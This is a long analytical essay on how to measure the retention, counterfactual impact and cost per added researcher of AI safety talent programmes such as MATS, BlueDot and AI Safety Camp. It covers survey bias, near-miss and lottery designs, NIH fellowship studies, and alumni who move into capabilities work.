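| MATS, summer 2023 to summer 2025 | MATS, 2025 | 106; response rate unpublished | Work at an AI safety organisation | Up to about two years | Unclear |
| MATS, all fellows | MATS, for 2026 applicants | Unpublished | Work "directly in AI safety/security" | Varied | About 80% |
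| Nine fellowships | Clay | 647 with LinkedIn profiles | Clay's own judgement | From none to several years | About 80% |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | ARENA, 2025 | 27 | Confirmed full-time job within four months | None (last day) | 4 people (15%) |
| ARENA, spring 2026 | ARENA, 2026 | All 26 who finished | Confirmed full-time job within four months | None (last day) | 6 people (23%) |
| SPAR and Kairos's other programmes | Kairos, 2026 | Total unpublished | Full-time job at a core safety organisation | Varied | About 80 people |
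| Apart's hackathons and fellowship | Apart Research, 2025 | No matching total | Job placement | Varied | 30 placements |
| BlueDot's newer courses | BlueDot Impact, 2026 | Unpublished | "Impactful role", undefined | Within six months | 25% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. If BlueDot had counted side projects, as Arb's survey did, its 36% would presumably have been higher. If MATS had counted only jobs and internships in 2024, its 78% would have been 49%. A programme can therefore accurately report very different results for the same people.

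All these measures also count every participant equally. A member of ML4Good's staff guessed that the best three participants on one of its courses often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If that is right, a programme could succeed despite losing most of its participants, or fail despite keeping 80% of them because the most capable ones left. Retention figures are most useful alongside a record of what participants did while they stayed in the field.

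### What the missing answers could hide

Response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. The 2024 MATS survey gives enough information to work out how large this error could be.

If the 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni. Of the 72, 56 (78%) worked in AI safety. The share of all alumni working in the field was therefore between 36% (56 of 157, if none of the other 85 did) and 90% (141 of 157, if all of them did), assuming everyone who replied told the truth.

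The table shows the overall rate under a few assumptions about the 85 people who did not reply.

| Share of non-respondents in the field | People in the field, out of 157 | Overall retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 36% |
| 25% | about 77 | 49% |
| 50% | about 99 | 63% |
| 78% (same as respondents) | about 122 | 78% |
| 100% | 141 | 90% |

The two extremes are very unlikely, but the survey can't show which of the rows between them is closest. Someone who has gone back to ordinary software work may see little point in answering questions about alignment research, which would make the published 78% too high. A busy researcher at an AI company may not answer either, which would make it too low. Most people who run such surveys expect the first effect to be stronger, an expectation also stated in the 2025 MATS analysis.

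The limits are lower if we count only people with jobs or internships. About 35 of the 72 respondents were in this group, so the true share was between 22% and 76%. A funder who cares mainly about steady employment can't tell from this range whether most participants found it.

The gap between the lowest and highest possible figures equals the share of people who did not answer. For MATS it is 54 percentage points. For Arb's survey of the camp it is 90 points, because only 24 of 249 people replied. Of those, 17 had AI safety work or side projects, so the share among all 249 could be anywhere from 7%, if nobody else did, to 97%, if everyone who didn't reply did too. Surveying more people would not narrow the gap unless a larger share replied. A survey of 1,570 alumni with a 46% response rate would still leave a gap of 54 points.

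Looking people up reduces the uncertainty. If MATS had searched for the 85 missing alumni and found out what 60 of them were doing, only 25 would have remained unknown, and the gap would have shrunk from 54 points to 16. At ten minutes a person, the search would have taken about 14 hours. BlueDot looked people up for its 2022 course, so its lower figure of 36% is better evidence than MATS's higher one. BlueDot's search probably missed some people, so 36% is more likely to be too low than too high.

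Readers can't calculate limits in the same way for the newer claim that about 80% of MATS alumni work in the field, because MATS hasn't published the number of alumni whose work it knows about. Nobody outside MATS can tell whether the figure comes from a survey, a search or both.

### Why one date is not enough

Even if every participant answered, a survey would show only who was in the field when it was taken. Someone who started a safety job last week counts the same as someone who has held one for three years. The former AI Safety Camp participant who went on to MATS had been an independent researcher for about a year and had roughly eight and a half months of funding left. A survey that month would have counted this person as in the field, without showing that they might no longer be in it a year later.

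A single survey also mixes people who finished at different times. This makes retention look better in a growing programme, because most of its alumni are recent. If an invented fellowship doubles in size every year, and 90% of its fellows are still in the field after one year, 70% after two and 50% after three, the largest group in the survey will be the one with 90% retention.

| Time since the fellowship | Fellows | Still in the field |
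|---|---|---|
| One year | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Two years | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Three years | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All fellows together | 700 | 550 (79%) |

The fellowship could truthfully advertise that 79% of its alumni work in AI safety, even though half leave within three years. If it had taken the same number of fellows each year, the combined figure would have been 70%. There is no evidence that MATS loses people at this rate. But many of its alumni are also recent, so its 80% figure is consistent both with most of them staying for a decade and with most starting to leave after two years.

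Early results can also understate how many participants enter the field. A student who finishes a SPAR project may need two more years to complete a degree. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth of those in SPAR, took one to three years to start making a difference. It now thinks five to nine months is typical for that group. Among the other participants, a check after six months would miss some who enter the field later.

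Following up with the same participants every year could show how many never entered the field, how many entered and left, and how many arrived late. A programme would list everyone who started, including those who dropped out, and record what each person was doing one, two and three years later. It would separately count people with jobs, independent researchers on grants, students and people on another fellowship. The records could also show whether people tend to leave when a first grant or contract ends. If they do, funders would have a reason to offer longer ones.

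Follow-up surveys have to keep reaching the people who leave the field, or retention will seem stable when it isn't. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 alumni work in the field after one year and 60 do after two. If 54 of those 60 answer the second survey, but only 14 of the other 40 do, the programme will report that 54 of 68 respondents (79%) are in the field. It will seem to have kept almost everyone, although a quarter of those in the field after the first year have left. The programme could avoid this mistake by always dividing by the original 100 and listing the people it couldn't find.

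Thomas-Walters proposes that all programmes use the same main measure, which is whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Anyone can check this for most people without a survey, because jobs and papers are usually public. A common definition would also let readers compare programmes fairly. Because the measure covers only one date, programmes would have to repeat the check a year or two later to learn whether people stay in the field.

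Kidd objects to waiting for results because AI may match people at most tasks within a few years. Kidd also says the most important things MATS alumni do, such as starting organisations, typically happen six to 18 months after the programme. This is a real difficulty for new cohorts, but the first cohort finished more than four years ago, and MATS already knows who was in it. Searching for each of MATS's 446 fellows for ten minutes would take about 74 hours, and LinkedIn profiles usually show when each job began and ended. MATS could therefore publish one-, two- and three-year figures for its older cohorts now. It has done some follow-up before, surveying and interviewing 18 fellows from its spring 2024 extension about five months after they finished.

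Clay says the LinkedIn dataset could be used to calculate the same one-, two- and three-year rates, and has asked for collaborators. Another possible source is Talent Commons, a shared database that Kairos is building with other organisations to help employers find candidates. Kairos says the database could also be used to track what happens to people after a programme. Participants will be able to see their own records and opt out, as they should. Those who leave AI safety will have the least reason to stay in a database of candidates for AI safety jobs, so Kairos will need to report how many people have opted out.

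## What the programmes change, and at what cost

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, and 80 of them work in AI safety two years later. If 75 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship added five researchers. If only 20 would have, it added 60, with the same 80% retention rate.

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is especially hard to estimate for selective programmes, because they look for able, committed people, who are also the most likely to find another way into the field. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* suggests that MATS may therefore be measuring how well it picks people and reporting this as the effect of the fellowship. But respondents may also have been willing to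 take part unpaid because they thought nothing else would help them as much.

A comparison group could separate the two explanations, but none of the 17 programmes in that audit has published one.

### The cost of one more researcher

A funder who wants to know what it costs to add someone to the field can use this formula:

**cost per added researcher = total cost ÷ (participants × (share in the field with the programme − share in the field without it) × share who remain)**

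The subtraction removes people who would have entered anyway. The last term removes those who enter because of the programme but soon leave.

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course has the best published figures for estimating the cost of adding one person to the field. It offered places to 342 people at a cost of £440 each, or £150,480 in all. Eighteen of them already worked in AI safety, and about two years later 123 did. If none of the additional 105 would have entered the field without the course, it cost about £1,430 for each person it added.

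That is much too generous, because 85 of the 105 had already told BlueDot that they hoped to work in the field. BlueDot credits the course with bringing in the other 20, so the cost rises to about £7,520 for each of them. In the formula, 36% of participants work in the field after taking the course, and 30% would have done so without it. If half of the 20 later leave, the cost doubles to about £15,050 for each person who stays.

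Even 20 may be too many, because BlueDot believes only that "most" of them would otherwise be doing something else. The table shows how much depends on this judgement.

| People who would have been in the field anyway | People added | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 105 | £1,430 |
| 70 | 53 | £2,840 |
| 103 (BlueDot's estimate) | 20 | £7,520 |
| 113 | 10 | £15,050 |
| 118 | 5 | £30,100 |

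Raising the figure from 103 to 113 changes the guess for only 3% of the participants, but it doubles the cost. BlueDot made these guesses by comparing people's applications with their later careers and survey answers, and nobody can make such guesses accurately to within 3%.

The formula also counts no benefit for the 85 people who already wanted to enter the field, although BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner. Ryan Kidd says that MATS, too, mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get hired. A fairer measure for such programmes would be the extra years of work they produce. If the course got those 85 people started three months sooner on average, it added about 21 years of work. If the 20 added people each stay for two years, they contribute another 40. The cost would then be about £2,460 per extra year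 of work. The three months and the two years are invented, because BlueDot has published neither figure.

### The same sum for AI Safety Camp and MATS

Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp costs $6,000 to $60,000 for each new researcher, across its full range of assumptions. For comparison, it found that Long-Term Future Fund grants for people learning research skills averaged $53,000 a year.

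MATS has not published a full cost per fellow, but we can estimate one for 2023–24. In a funding appeal, MATS put the cost of taking one person through the programme at about $35,000, not counting staff time. It had eight full-time staff and ran two programmes a year, the latest with 60 people. If each employee cost $150,000 a year, including overheads, staff time would add $10,000 per fellow, for a total of about $45,000.

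MATS also told donors that it could add one more fellow for $22,400 to $24,400. A donor deciding whether to enlarge a programme should use this lower figure, since the staff and office are already there, but judging whether the programme should exist at all requires the full cost.

The cost has probably risen since then. Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), a listing for applicants, lists a stipend of $12,500 and a computing budget of $20,000 for the autumn programme. Together these come to $32,500 before housing, meals, travel and staff, though some fellows may not spend their whole computing budget.

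There is no figure for the share of MATS fellows who would have entered the field without the fellowship. If the fellowship raises the share who enter the field by 50 percentage points, each additional researcher costs $90,000. The cost is $180,000 at 25 points and $450,000 at 10 points. The table converts BlueDot's costs at $1.27 to the pound.

| Programme | Cost per participant | People added per 100 participants | Cost per added researcher |
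|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | about $560 | 6 (BlueDot's judgement) | about $9,600 |
| AI Safety Camp, online editions | $600–$3,000 | 5–10 (Arb's estimate) | $6,000–$60,000 |
| MATS, 2023–24 | about $45,000 | 10–50 (assumed) | $90,000–$450,000 |

All three rows assume that everyone who is added stays.

The people that MATS and BlueDot each add may differ greatly in skill and seniority, so it doesn't follow that funders should move their money from MATS to BlueDot. A funder might pay $450,000 for someone who starts an organisation like Apollo Research, but much less for someone who spends a year on minor projects. One person who attended both AI Safety Camp and MATS thought the camp had less impact but was still well worth running because it was about 50 times cheaper.

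The programmes also depend on one another. If someone became a researcher through a course, a camp and a fellowship, and would have dropped out had any one been missing, each of the three made the difference. The cost of producing that researcher is the sum of all three, so comparing the course's cost with the fellowship's makes little sense.

Unpaid work distorts the comparison further. A team member at the current AI Safety Camp works about 140 hours. At $20 an hour, 100 people would contribute $280,000 of labour, more than four times the cash cost of the cheapest edition. MATS pays its fellows, so more of the cost appears in its budget, but its mentors volunteer their time. Experienced mentors are scarce, so their time may be worth more to the field than any hourly rate would reflect.

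### Jobs that someone else would have taken

Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. If a fellowship helps an applicant get a research job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the applicant benefits but the employer gets the same amount of research.

This matters when a typical hiring round has 20 candidates who look ready to move forward. If 15 of the 20 people BlueDot added took jobs that equally good applicants would have filled, the course added only five people on net, at about £30,100 each. The loss would be smaller if the displaced applicants found other safety jobs, and there might be no loss from people who start new organisations or bring in money from outside the field.

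Answers to MATS's 2025 alumni survey suggest that displacement could be common. When describing how the fellowship had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference, MATS reports. Skills were the most common answer, but the last three, which mainly help someone get hired, received 75 mentions in total. Better skills can help a researcher do more good in any job, whereas a stronger CV may only change who gets hired.

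Even then, employers save time if a fellowship has already found and tested good candidates. Several readers of the audit thought this should count as a benefit, and Thomas-Walters agreed. Researchers could estimate its value by asking employers what they would have spent to find the same person.

Employers could also help measure displacement. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. The audit found only one organisation that comes close to this, 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate.

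### What participants say made the difference

Most available evidence on counterfactual effects comes from asking participants. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. MATS combined these two very different answers into one figure. Another 10% said the fellowship had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

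The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* asked more concretely what fellows might have done that winter instead. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% named independent research with a mentor. Another 21% might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% might have taken classes. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% might have done independent alignment research anyway. These answers are weak evidence about whole careers, because someone working alone might have given up by spring, and someone at a technology company might have joined a safety team a year later.

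Founders may give better answers because they know how close they were to starting an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the fellowship. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Hoogland's answer is useful because it distinguishes speeding up an agenda from creating it. Neither founder can know whether someone else would have started a similar organisation.

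Fellows also tend to be grateful to a programme that paid, housed and taught them, and may not want to criticise it if they still need its references. They are still worth asking, because they know about other offers and plans that no CV will show. But a programme should ask applicants about these before deciding whom to accept, rather than rely on what fellows remember years later.

### A survey of people who arrived

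Coefficient Giving ran a larger survey in 2023, asking 329 people what had most influenced their careers. They all worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, mainly AI. They included employees of AI companies, staff at safety organisations and promising people early in their careers.

In one open-ended question, respondents listed their four most important influences, which could include a partner or their own curiosity. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

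This is better evidence than a programme's survey of its own alumni, because respondents had not all come through one programme and nobody prompted them to mention any. Their answers make it hard to believe that the programmes play no part in people's careers. But Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and it surveyed people who had already entered the field or seemed likely to, so it left out those who attended the same groups and conferences and then did something else.

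Suppose 1,000 students take a course and another 1,000, equally interested, do not. If 100 from each group later enter AI safety, the course had no effect on how many entered. But if a funder surveys those 200 entrants, half will have taken the course, and most of that half may sincerely call it an important influence. The funder could then report that its course influenced up to 50% of people in the field.

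The survey can also favour large programmes over effective ones. If nearly every university has a group, many people who enter the field will have passed through one, whether or not it changed their plans.

A programme can be an important influence on someone who would have entered the field without it. Julian Hazell, who worked on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, credits one of its career grants and a GovAI fellowship with making him useful much sooner, but he thinks he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway. He could have listed both programmes among his top four influences on the survey, and readers could easily have concluded that the programmes brought him into the field.

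Detailed histories are sometimes more convincing than the percentages. Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, went to a retreat in California expecting to stay three days. Someone there offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp, and he stayed six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood Research, during which he met the person who later offered him his current job. The retreat plausibly changed his career, although he had cared about AI since high school and might have found another route. A grantmaker chose his story because she thought he was doing high-impact work, so it isn't evidence of how often such retreats change careers.

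Funders still have to rely on this sort of evidence. In 2026, Coefficient Giving estimated that each dollar it gave in a round of grants to career programmes, many of them outside effective altruism, would create about $5,500 of social benefit. It called the estimates early and uncertain. It had also found that applicants tracked their results very differently, and was considering a project to set clearer standards.

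### Comparing the last people in with the first people out

Fellowships reject many applicants who are nearly as good as those they accept. These applicants are a much better comparison group than the general public, because they wanted the same thing and had similar records. If 80% of the applicants whom a programme narrowly accepted are working in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 65% of those it narrowly rejected, a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect is 15 percentage points.

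Researchers call the more exact version of this method regression discontinuity. It relies on the fact that applicants' chances of success should rise smoothly with their scores, while their chance of getting a place jumps at the cut-off. A programme could run such a study on past applicants in five steps:

1. Decide what counts as success and publish the definition and planned analysis before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a programme could try several definitions and report the best.
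2. List everyone who scored within a few points of the cut-off, including anyone the programme accepted or rejected out of order.
3. Look up what they were all doing 18 months after the decision. The person who does this should not know who got in.
4. Draw one line through the results for people above the cut-off and another for people below it.
5. Measure the gap between the lines where they meet the cut-off. This gap is the estimated effect.

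The study would not change who gets in, and mentors would not be asked to take fellows they don't want. Researchers would need to handle personal data carefully, because applicants gave their details for selection, not for research on their careers. Thomas-Walters recommends asking for consent or documenting a legal basis for using the data, and removing names before the analysis.

MATS would be difficult to study in this way because its mentors make the final choices, so it has no single cut-off. It could instead compare the last people who got an offer from each group of mentors with the first people on that group's waiting list. Some on the waiting list will have gone to another fellowship, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than their next option rather than no fellowship at all.

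Small samples are a bigger problem. Suppose 60 people just got in and 60 just missed, and 80% of the first group and 65% of the second achieved the outcome being measured. The 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true effect could easily be zero or 30 points. With 500 people in each group, the margin would fall to about five and a half points. To reach that size, most fellowships would need to combine several cohorts or pool their data with other programmes.

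The method also measures the effect only on people near the cut-off. A member of ML4Good's staff objected that its courses mainly exist for the best few participants, who are never near the cut-off. Replying to another reader with a similar worry, Thomas-Walters said that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to get into the field without help. Both points have some force. A funder could use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not to find out whether a fellowship helped its best fellow start an important organisation two years early.

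### Results from postdoctoral fellowships

Medical research has larger programmes and longer records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for fellowships for scientists with new doctorates to do research under a mentor. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH mostly funds those with the best scores until the money runs out.

In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000. They compared the publications of applicants with scores on either side of the funding line, and also made a standard statistical comparison of the whole group. The two methods gave similar results, with a fellowship leading to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%.

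Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) have since challenged this result in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*. They studied applications from 1996 to 2008 and interviewed NIH staff about their decisions. They found that about one decision in eight went against the order of the scores, because staff also considered the institutes' research priorities and the quality of the training offered. The researchers thought this was too much discretion for a method that depends on a cut-off.

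They instead matched each fellow with unsuccessful applicants to the same NIH institute who had similar scores and backgrounds. Fellows were 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to win an NIH research award four or more years later. They were also 2.6 to 4.6 points more likely to win one of the major grants that mark an independent scientist.

Fellows' later achievements can overstate the effect of the fellowship. 25.6% of fellows later won a research award, compared with 12.6% of the other applicants, a gap of 13 points. In the matched comparison, only a third to a half of that gap remains. The rest apparently came from differences that existed before the fellowship. Matching can't account for unrecorded differences, such as determination, so the true effect may be smaller still.

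Heggeness and colleagues put the cost of a two-year fellowship at about $120,000. Dividing this by their estimates of the fellowship's effect gives $1.9 million to $3 million for each additional person who won a later award. That figure is high, but the money also paid for two years of research by every fellow. A cost per added researcher for MATS would likewise leave out the papers its fellows produce during the programme.

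Not every study finds a benefit. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners of a Russian grant in medicine with rejected applicants and found no additional increase in articles, citations or completed doctorates among the winners. When the study combined this result with others from the US, Germany, Norway and Denmark, it found a small effect, which it attributed to the winners already having published more rather than to the money.

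These scientists had mostly chosen their field before they applied, while many AI safety fellows are trying to enter a new one. So a fellowship could make more difference in AI safety, especially to someone who knows nobody there. But the medical studies give no reason to assume that fellowships cause most of what successful fellows do.

### Drawing lots to find out

A lottery among equally suitable applicants would show more clearly what a programme changes. A programme could fill its last places this way and follow both the winners and the losers for several years. Because only chance separates the two groups, they should be similar on average, even in things an application doesn't record, such as ambition or family support.

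The programme would have to analyse everyone in the group the draw assigned them to. If it dropped winners who turned down their place, or losers who found another fellowship, the groups might no longer be comparable.

When readers of the audit proposed a similar trial for MATS, Kidd objected that the results would take a long time. Kidd also worried about wasting a leading mentor's time on a slightly weaker fellow, and doubted that the findings would change many decisions. One of the readers replied that a trial might show how the fellowship helps. For example, the fellowship might help people get more jobs but not better ones.

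Kidd's argument about mentors is weaker if the mentors have already approved everyone in the draw. The problem of small numbers is harder to avoid. If a programme drew 36 winners from 99 approved applicants, and 80% of the winners and 65% of the losers later worked in the field, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Halving that margin would take around four such rounds. Thomas-Walters thinks that if time is short, programmes should begin with past applicants, whose results already exist.

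A lottery could also seem unfair to an applicant who would otherwise have ranked just above the cutoff. One supporter suggested explaining the rules in advance and giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified for the draw. Some employers might value the certificate. It would also slightly reduce the measured effect of the fellowship, because part of that effect comes from having the fellowship's name on a CV.

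### Alumni who make AI more capable

Some critics think field-building can do harm, because it teaches people about advanced AI and introduces them to AI companies, where some end up making the systems more powerful, which people in the field call capabilities work. In 2023, MATS listed the worry that programmes encourage talent that "ends up furthering capabilities" among criticisms it considered real and important.

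There are two rough estimates of how often this happens. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 of the 647 people in the LinkedIn dataset, worked at leading AI companies but not explicitly on a safety team. In the 2026 debate about field-building, a participant from MATS said its alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If about 80% of alumni work in safety, then about 10% work on capabilities, more than twice Clay's figure.

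Both estimates may be roughly right. Clay's dataset includes policy and journalism fellowships, whose alumni are less likely to build AI systems, and it counts only the leading companies. Some of Clay's 30 may also do security or policy work. But Clay made the estimate quickly, and the MATS participant gave no definitions.

Whether eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher is a good enough ratio depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does compared with the good a safety researcher does. If the two are equal, the harm cancels an eighth of the benefit, and if the harm is eight times as large, it cancels all of it. The participant from MATS thought the effects would cancel at about one safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, and that an estimate of one for every ten was not unreasonable. On either estimate, the harm from MATS alumni would be close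 to negligible.

The argument for such a tolerant ratio is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities. Another participant in the debate imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, the first would grow by 5% and the second by 50%, leaving 7 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher instead of 10.

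But the ratio may be the wrong measure. If the additional capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems closer, safety researchers have less time, however many of them there are. One critic also objected to counting everyone with a safety job as a benefit. Methods that make current models follow instructions can help companies build and sell stronger ones, even if those methods would fail on systems much smarter than people. Kidd acknowledges serious disagreement over whether one such method, training models on human ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety.

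An average can also hide a few people with enormous influence. One participant argued that concern about the risks of AI helped inspire the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If field-building is to blame for these companies, its effect so far may have been strongly negative. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who started the debate replied that field-building must then also get credit for the whole movement to reduce the risks, without which the world would have been less prepared for them. She added that AI now attracts so much money and interest that a few more recruits would speed up its development much less than they might have in the past.

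Another participant thought it made little sense to judge the programmes together because some were very good and others very bad. The most useful short test, they thought, was where a programme sends people. Some go to jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, while others mainly help people understand what is happening.

The count of capabilities jobs has the same flaw as a retention rate, because some of these alumni would have joined an AI company anyway. A near-miss study could measure this too, if it recorded capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs. If 10% of fellows and 15% of similar rejected applicants went into capabilities work, the fellowship would have kept some people out of that work, even though critics could point to dozens of alumni doing it.
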